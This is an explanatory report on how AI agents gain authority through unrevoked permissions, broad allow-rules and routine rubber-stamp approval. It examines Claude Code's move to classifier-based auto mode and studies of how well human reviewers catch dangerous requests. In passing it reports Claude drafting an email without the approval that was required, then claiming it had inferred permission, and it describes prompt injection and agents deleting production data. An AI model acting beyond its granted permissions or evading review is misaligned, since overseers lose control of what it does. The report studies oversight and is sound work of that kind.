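# How AI systems can gain authority through unrevoked permissions and routine approval

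## How software gets authority, and how it can grow unnoticed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases. It can do these things only where it holds a permission, which is a technical or legal grant that lets a person or program take a given kind of action. People tend to grant permissions one at a time, for practical reasons, and together these can allow much more than any of them intended. Security engineers have seen permissions build up this way for decades, mostly among human employees and ordinary programs. Economists have studied a related problem, in which a boss approves every request and so no longer decides very much. AI agents combine the two problems because they collect permissions and also produce many requests for approval.

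Suppose a team wants an agent to monitor its company's servers and report faults. Someone gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick to set up, and nobody worries because the agent will only look. The reports are good, so the team decides to have the agent repair the faults too. Repairs require write access, and instead of redesigning the role, somebody grants a wider one than the job needs. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 describes these two steps as a common pattern and says that teams rarely review them afterward. At first, the agent asks for approval before each repair. After approving dozens of these requests, the engineer on duty clicks "Always allow", and the agent can then change the servers without asking anyone. Each of the three choices was sensible at the time, and a different person may have made each one, but nobody had to decide whether an AI system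 should repair the company's servers unsupervised.

### How a program comes to be able to act

A program can act on another system only if that system accepts its requests. People can arrange this in several ways, the oldest of which is the account. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the holder of an account a "principal", the entity that receives authorizations and that people can therefore hold accountable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the usual procedure for creating an account in *Personnel / User Issues*, a chapter of Guttman and Roback's *An Introduction to Computer Security* (1995). A supervisor requests the account and states the level of access, and the systems staff create it to match. If several employees do the same job, the staff prepare one set of permissions, now called a role,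 for all of them.

Programs usually prove who they are with an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts from whoever holds it. An agent may have its own account and tokens. It may also borrow the permissions of the person using it. An employee who connects an agent to a mailbox, for example, lets it reach whatever the employee can reach there, although whoever set that access had a human in mind. Microsoft finds that teams often cannot say which of these arrangements, or what mixture of them, is in use. After an accident, the logs may then show which tool ran but not who authorized it. Permissions also combine. If someone connects an agent to the company's mail, documents, support tickets and source code, each connection may look harmless, but the agent can carry information from one system to another and combine actions in ways nobody approved.

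A person can still intervene at the approval prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of safeguard a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access is allowed, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Most agents let the user skip the prompt by saving an allow-rule, which permits a class of actions without asking again. The software then applies the user's earlier answer to later cases. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any proposal to store the result of an authority check, because the authority may change after the check.

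Permission prompts vary in how much control they give users in practice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without showing a prompt. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their instructions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, giving a session access to a folder took one click, but they found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. A user would have to use the operating system or uninstall the program.

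### Creep, fatigue and the rubber stamp

Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions beyond what a person or program currently needs, because organizations grant permissions faster than they withdraw them. A typical case is an employee who changes jobs within a firm. TechTarget's *privilege creep*, a trade-press reference entry, explains that the employee may need the old permissions during the transition, but employers rarely revoke them afterwards. NIST reported many instances in 1995 under the name "authorization creep". It also observed that slow processing of access requests makes the problem worse because, to avoid waiting later, people ask for more access than they need.

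People are likely to grant permissions faster than they withdraw them, because a missing permission stops work and draws complaints, while a surplus one disturbs nobody. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that a mistake in a protection mechanism that refuses access is soon noticed, but one that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use.

The standard remedy is a periodic review. NIST recommended that the manager of each application review every user's access each month and sign the list. This works only if the manager reads the list before signing it. Systems staff cannot do the review alone because they can check only that people have the access their managers once specified, and the managers' needs change.

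Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when someone has to approve many requests. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users overwhelmed by prompts tended to grant too much. Fatigue can lead to rubber-stamping, which is approving as a formality, without an examination that could lead to refusal. Haste or deference can also cause rubber-stamping, even on the first request of the day. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong, and it can affect even a rested reviewer with plenty of time.

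A high approval rate doesn't imply any of these. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, two of them harmful. One reviewer refuses only the two harmful requests, while another refuses two harmless ones and approves the rest. Both approve 98 percent, but they differ in catch rate, the share of requests deserving refusal that a reviewer refuses. The first reviewer's catch rate is 100 percent and the second's is zero.

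*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that helps distinguish these processes from theft and from open delegation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the case, an organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at deployment. This is open delegation, though perhaps careless, because somebody entitled to give the agent that access chose to do so. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and treat its actions as trustworthy. The agent's influence grows, although nobody granted it that influence and no list of permissions changed. The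 theft occurs when an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments.

Only the attacker steals access, and the organisation can respond by shutting the attacker out. Privilege creep involves no intruder, because someone with the right to do so made every grant. Rubber-stamping also leaves a genuine approval on file, and the record looks the same as it would if the approver had thought about the request for an hour. The processes do make each other worse, since an attacker who takes over an agent also gets all the permissions it didn't need.

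### Least privilege, and access that ends by itself

Engineers have long had a principle against surplus permissions, called least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in 1975 among eight design principles, writing that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They called their principles warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to re-examine the design. In an informal 1973 note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer had looked for violations in Multics, an early shared operating system, and most seemed to him to come from short-term convenience or a lack of any other guidance.

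The principle assumes that someone can specify what a task requires. This is easy for a program that prints cheques. But agents pursue what the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call "underspecified objectives", and an agent told to keep the servers running has no fixed list of actions. Whoever sets its permissions has to guess which ones it will need, and has good reason to grant too many, because people complain only when it has too few.

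It is easier to limit how long access lasts than what it covers. Standing access stays in force until someone removes it, while just-in-time access covers one task and expires when the task ends. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a stable identity with a minimal role, raising its permissions for a particular piece of work, and letting them drop back automatically afterwards. The extra access then ends even if an administrator forgets about it. However, every expiry can lead to a new request, and if a person has to approve each one, a measure against privilege creep causes approval fatigue. If software approves the requests instead, somebody has to decide what that software may approve.

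### Formal and real authority

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but not who really decides when a person must approve each action. The most useful tool for that question is the distinction in economics between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is actual control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

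The model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, here a human subordinate. They can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike at the start, and for each party at least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each party can investigate, at a cost that rises with effort. With probability E, the principal learns what all the projects are worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same information with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent then makes a recommendation, and the principal, who has the formal authority, chooses.

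If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If she has not and the agent has, he proposes *his* favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. So the agent's proposal prevails through her ignorance with probability

(1 − E)e

and in that event the agent has real authority without any formal authority. (An informed principal may also choose the agent's favourite project, when it happens to be hers too. The choice is then still hers.)

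The principal is not being foolish when she accepts. Write B for her gain from her own favourite project and αB for her average gain from the agent's favourite, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her investigating. The middle term is positive, so when she knows nothing, signing beats both refusing and guessing.

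The boss investigates until the value to her of a little more knowledge, (1 − αe)B, equals the marginal cost of her effort. Having many subordinates to supervise raises the marginal cost of attending to each one, so E falls. A subordinate whose boss rarely interferes also has more reason to investigate, because she overrules his proposals less often, so e rises. Overload therefore increases both factors in (1 − E)e.

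Suppose a reviewer has time to study nine proposals a day and e stays at 0.9. With twelve proposals a day, E is 0.75, and 22.5 percent of the time the agent's proposal prevails because she is uninformed. With ninety, E is 0.1 and that rises to 81 percent. The rules haven't changed, and she can still refuse any proposal, but she has no grounds for refusing most of them. Urgency has a similar effect in the model. The sooner a project loses its value, the less the principal checks, and if she trusts the agent enough, she signs without checking at all.

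Aghion and Tirole see a benefit as well as a failure in this loss of control, because it encourages subordinates to take initiative. In their model, the best-run firm always operates with some overload. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's deliberate choice to let small matters go when she could intervene. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent starts work without prior approval and the principal may stop it afterwards, at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when letting a poor choice stand would lose her more than stopping it. An allow-rule combined with a later look at the logs works in much the same way, so a mistake stands whenever reversing it would lose her more than leaving it.

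Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. The first is that an uninformed subordinate admits his ignorance and recommends doing nothing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that language models may instead produce plausible answers when they lack knowledge. If an AI agent always proposes something, a reviewer who signs whenever she is uninformed will approve its proposals unchecked with probability 1 − E, including baseless ones. The second assumption is that the subordinate's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than no project. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that if a proposal might cause a loss, the principal should sign only after seeing information that rules this out. A destructive command among many useful ones is such a proposal, so the argument for signing without information no longer holds.

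They suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count must be corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled.

### A test for "no single decision"

Whether this kind of drift can give AI systems substantial authority that nobody decided to grant depends on what counts as deciding. In every case below, from coding assistants to military targeting, authority counts as having grown "without any single decision" if no one with the power to grant the final total ever considered and approved it.

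The final total is everything the system can do or in effect decides at the end, including which actions it can take, on which systems, for how long, and with what human check remaining. The power to grant it matters because many people who contribute to the total could not have granted all of it. The engineer who clicked "Always allow" could approve repairs, but probably had no right to hand over the running of the servers. A software maker that ships a permissive default has control over its product but not over its customers' machines. Signing is not enough to count as having "considered" the total, since a head of operations could sign an access list that includes the agent without reading it.

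But if she had looked at the read access, the write access and the missing prompt together and found them acceptable, that would be open delegation, however many small steps came before it. If she learned of the whole arrangement later and knowingly left it in place, it would be open delegation at least from then on. Without this condition, the test would be too easy to pass, because large organisations rarely set anything up in a single step.

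Slow growth in an agent's access does not prove drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations widen access in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it and when to roll it back. If someone with the authority to change it reviews all of the agent's access at each phase, the access it has is the result of a deliberate decision each time.

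In some cases, the test will give a divided answer. Microsoft warns of teams that grant an agent a broad administrator's role to get a pilot moving and never cut it back once the pilot works. Somebody may well have considered how far that access reached, but nobody may have decided to make it permanent. Rubber-stamping can divide the answer more sharply. An organisation that requires a human to approve every action has considered letting the system decide alone and rejected the idea. If the approvals then become a formality, the system gains real authority, contrary to the only decision anyone made.

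## Claude Code: from asking every time to not asking by default

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer gives it a task in a terminal or code editor, and it reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before every edit and most commands. By the end of September, new interactive sessions on every plan started in a mode where a second AI model checks the actions and the developer sees few prompts. Anthropic published usage figures several times along the way, so outsiders can see how people responded to the prompts before the default changed.

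### What each answer grants

A permission prompt shows the developer the command that Claude wants to run, but not what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one example they give, a routine build command is run in a project that contains a malicious component. The prompt would show only the build command, while the component's script read the user's login key and altered their shell settings. A developer could read that prompt carefully and still approve it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means that reading a prompt doesn't always make an uninformed principal informed.

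The developer can refuse, allow the action once, or give an answer that also covers later actions. These answers differ a lot in how much they allow and for how long.

| Choice | What Claude may then do without asking | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | That one action | Until the action finishes |
| "Don't ask again" for a file edit | Edit files | Until the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Run that command in that project's folder | Until someone deletes the rule |
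| An allow-rule written by hand | Run every command that matches a pattern | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Bypass mode | Almost anything | For the session, or for every session if the user makes it the default |

The third of these is permanent, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a developer can grant lasting access with one keystroke in the middle of other work. That access is fairly narrow. Anthropic says Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything that answer would allow. Rules that developers write themselves can be much broader. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with the word "python". Python is a programming language, and the command runs whatever program follows it, so the rule also lets Claude delete a folder or upload a password file through Python.

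Bypass mode turns off the prompts and nearly all the safety checks. One way to start it is with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. In its documentation, Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments where Claude can't damage the host machine. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning, and the user has to accept responsibility for what Claude does without permission checks. Claude Code saves that answer and skips the warning in later sessions. A few commands still bring up a prompt, such as one that would delete the user's home directory. A later version added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes that prompt as well.

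### What users did with the prompts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.)

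Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. Newcomers check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is close to Aghion and Tirole's intermediate arrangement, and it can be a sensible way to supervise.

But the interruption rate is weak evidence that users were guarding against harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). Less often, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many. Interruptions should also rise somewhat when prompts disappear, because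 a user who would have refused at a prompt now has to interrupt instead. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and it seems unlikely that many users watched them from start to finish.

The published curve for auto-approval doesn't establish that individual users' habits loosened over time, though they may well have. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been setting the product up the way they wanted it. The rise may also partly reflect which users reached high session counts. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day or more, and such heavy users may have been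 keener on auto-approval from the start.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93 percent approval rate for permission prompts and warned of approval fatigue. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97 percent. Refusals thus fell from 7 percent to 3 percent in five months, but the models and the group of people still using manual approval also changed over that period. Better models should produce fewer requests worth refusing, so the drop may not reflect a decline in vigilance.

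The approval rate also doesn't show what share of dangerous commands users catch, and Anthropic grants that most requests are probably harmless. Its better evidence is a comparison with plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, so people using the same product were willing to say no. But many of those rejections were probably ordinary requests for a revision, since the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", followed by a note on what to change. A plan also describes the work in terms the developer cares about, whereas a permission prompt shows one command out of perhaps hundreds. The comparison suggests that people engage when a question seems worth answering, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they let through.

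Settings files are more direct evidence, because they record permissions that people granted and kept. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5 percent allow any shell command outright and another 43 percent have rules like the Python one, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". It's unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything, or only of those with a rule, which would mean about a quarter of active users had such a rule.

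The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, a pace that could not last a year because the share would pass 100 percent. Some growth would occur even if nobody's attitude to risk changed, since a rule stays in the file until someone deletes it. This is a simple form of privilege creep. The March post says that many users set up these blanket rules for convenience, and a developer who added one to get through a tedious afternoon in April would still have it in June.

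Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the broadest grant of permission with one of the narrowest. More strikingly, 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Some of these sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, as the documentation advises, but the figure doesn't separate them from the rest. Zhong and colleagues likewise report that users facing frequent prompts often approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off. The 97 percent figure leaves out sessions with prompts switched off, because they have no approvals to count.

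### The change of default

Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview in the last week of March 2026, according to its release notes. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. The ordinary permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

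Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the existing defaults as "purposefully conservative" and offered the new mode as a middle path between them and bypass mode. At first only customers on the Team plan could use it. It reached individual Pro subscribers in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). In the first week of June, Anthropic offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services (Anthropic, 2026), though all users still had to opt in.

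On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had chosen a different default kept it, though some would see a one-time offer to switch. Enterprise customers and those on the cloud services still had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change.

That period was short. According to Anthropic's changelog, the default reached interactive sessions on other companies' clouds on 25 September, and interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider on 28 September. The next day it reached some non-interactive runs, in which a script starts Claude and nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic reversed that last step on 16 October, so these runs start in manual mode again, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged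 approval in advance, for example with an allow-rule. Claude Code also still starts in manual mode for organizations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the default beyond the coding tool where the company had collected its data. Enterprise administrators were to get an email before the change reached their organizations.

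Smaller changes continued in November. Claude can write "mods", add-on programs that change how Claude Code behaves. At the start of the month, Claude Code still asked before turning them on, but from 9 November it stopped asking in auto and bypass modes. The same release removed permission prompts for the actions that mods take, even where the user had written a rule requiring a prompt, although rules that forbid an action still apply. These were two lines in a very long list of changes. Other changes added restrictions. On 30 October, for instance, Anthropic added a setting that blocks Claude's file-editing tools from touching anything outside the project folders.

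### Ratified drift or a better check

Anthropic clearly decided to change the default, which may or may not amount to deciding to grant the authority. The dispute is about what the company was responding to.

According to one reading, users had already greatly weakened the approval requirement through hundreds of thousands of small choices, most of them made to get on with some other task, and Anthropic then cited those choices as a reason to drop the requirement. The product also made it easy to leave manual mode. In current versions, many shell-command prompts include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. When Claude presents a plan, the first option for accepting it normally starts the work in auto mode, so accepting the plan also changes who will review the steps.

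This reading is strongest for careful users. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. Less than five months later, auto mode became the starting mode for anyone who hadn't chosen another. Developers who were content to read every prompt had no reason to choose a mode before then, because manual approval was already the default.

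The change can also be read as replacing a failing check with a better one. If people approve almost everything, the prompts take time and may protect very little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary programs until the user leaves the mode, so the classifier reviews commands that the developer's Python rule had let through unchecked. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

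Both readings seem partly right, because the change affected users differently. It reduced what Claude could do without review for developers who relied on broad rules, but it removed a human check for those who read the prompts, unless they switched back. Bypass users had the least protection, yet for developers who had made bypass mode the default, nothing changed except perhaps an offer to switch.

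The evidence of drift is strong, and a model may well do better than an inattentive person, but that doesn't show it does better than a person who is asked fewer, more informative questions. The rejection rate for plans is some reason to think people would take such questions seriously. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a live service runs on.

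### How much safer auto mode is in real use

Anthropic tried to answer this with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was lower at every severity level the company tested.

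This wasn't a randomised comparison. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and users probably chose their mode partly according to the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who normally uses auto mode but switches out of it when working on production infrastructure, where he verifies each step by hand. If many people do this, the manual group contains more sessions in which a mistake would be severe, and it could look worse even with better reviewers. Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, which biases the comparison in the other direction by giving Claude more chances to do damage in each one.

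The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so without each mode's flagging rate, it can't show how often either mode leads to serious harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the monitoring flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although the two modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates really differed this much.

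It's also uncertain how much human review the manual sessions involved. About half of users had allow-rules, and a command that matches an allow-rule runs without a prompt even in manual mode. So the comparison is probably between auto mode and manual approval as people practised it. That is a fair test of whether the new default improved on the old one for typical users, but it shows very little about whether it did for careful reviewers.

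Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for a team to review before merging. These users chose the mode, so the 25 percent figure has the same selection problem as the safety comparison. Anthropic also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long-running work unattended for hours. Many of its customers pay by usage, and an agent adds no usage while it waits for approval. These interests don't make the safety figures wrong, but Anthropic chose the measures, published the results, and benefits when they favor auto mode.

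In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is clearly not going to produce safe behavior. He objected first that the classifier had still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned outside tests of this and reported very good results, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

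He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone triggered them in the wrong way. This is least privilege again, and it means that neither a tired human nor an imperfect model has to catch a request that the agent can't carry out. But nobody knows in advance everything a task will need, and Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

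### The review that comes afterward

Even without permission prompts, someone can in principle still review the finished code before it becomes part of the product. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning. He didn't need to approve each command that night if he was going to read the results properly the next day. Code review can't undo a deleted database or a leaked password, but it is the natural place to catch bad code.

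The best evidence on how well that check holds up comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Claude Code soon became the dominant tool there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and they can't determine from their data how much of it was due to AI.

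Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

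This is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overloaded boss. The chief technology officer had asked for more pull requests, and the published goal didn't call for less human review. But some of the change was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that much of the lost human review had accomplished little, and it's the best evidence in this case that the drift is harmless. He et al. are more cautious. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that reverts miss many defects and are a poor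 measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and fewer people were now reading the code.

One company with an ambitious target and unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a second set of figures. Its baseline is the first quarter of 2024, before agentic coding tools. Humans consistently reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from a baseline of about 50 percent to below 30 percent. Reviewers also commented less, even on code that showed no sign of AI. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines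 of code had fallen to 36 percent of the baseline for pull requests that used AI and to 46 percent for those that showed no sign of it.

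## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's bad request

If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those 5 has made no mistakes and has an approval rate of 99.5 percent. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, or refuse 30 per 1,000, and those refusals could include all 5 dangerous requests or none.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and in ordinary use nobody does. Some dangerous requests cause accidents, but one that happens to do no damage looks just like a safe one afterwards. Researchers therefore plant requests they know are bad and count how many are refused. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the share refused is a rough estimate of E, the probability that the boss knows the facts. This assumes that she approves whenever she is uninformed, so she refuses a bad request only when she is informed.

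### Planted commands and planted bugs

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts as they worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

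Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed.

The testers would have added very little as a second check, because they rarely caught the commands the classifier missed. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught about 5 percent of those. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

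Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Real Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of prompts overall. Someone who refused that share at random would catch 3 percent of the dangerous ones, so the testers' later rate was not far above chance.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The comparison is fair if chance alone decided who got the command late. But if some testers reached 50 prompts because they clicked through quickly from the start, the late group would do worse even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester saw the command or how many testers were in the late group.

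With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about 2 percentage points. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. That probably made them less careful than a developer at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was about to replace human approval with its own classifier. And the experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions included a block, which suggests that the classifier lets most work through. It doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

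The effects these objections describe would have to be very large for manual approval to be an effective safeguard. If real developers guarding their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 percent of them.

Researchers with no product at stake got a less extreme result when they planted errors in finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent.

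Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would learn little about its catch rate by asking reviewers how confident they were. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would help somewhat more, because participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Time was also a better indicator than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

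### When users write the rules in advance

If people review individual requests badly, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

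Yan compared three permission designs. In one, participants approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but none of them overreached.

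| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the user was asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model decides some, user the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User writes standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

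The main reason is that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the user still had to decide at a prompt. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to a prompt, and users approved 133 of them, so users had personally approved most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Yan says the experiment can't identify why people who had written rules approved so much more at the prompt than people who hadn't. If the people with rules had approved at the case-by-case group's 40 percent rate, about 39 percent of the overreaching actions would have run, almost the same as in that group. Filtering could explain part of the difference at the prompt, since the strictest people wrote "never" and didn't see those prompts. But it can't explain the gap in total blocking, which counts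 the actions that "never" rules stopped. One guess is that people who have just set up rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

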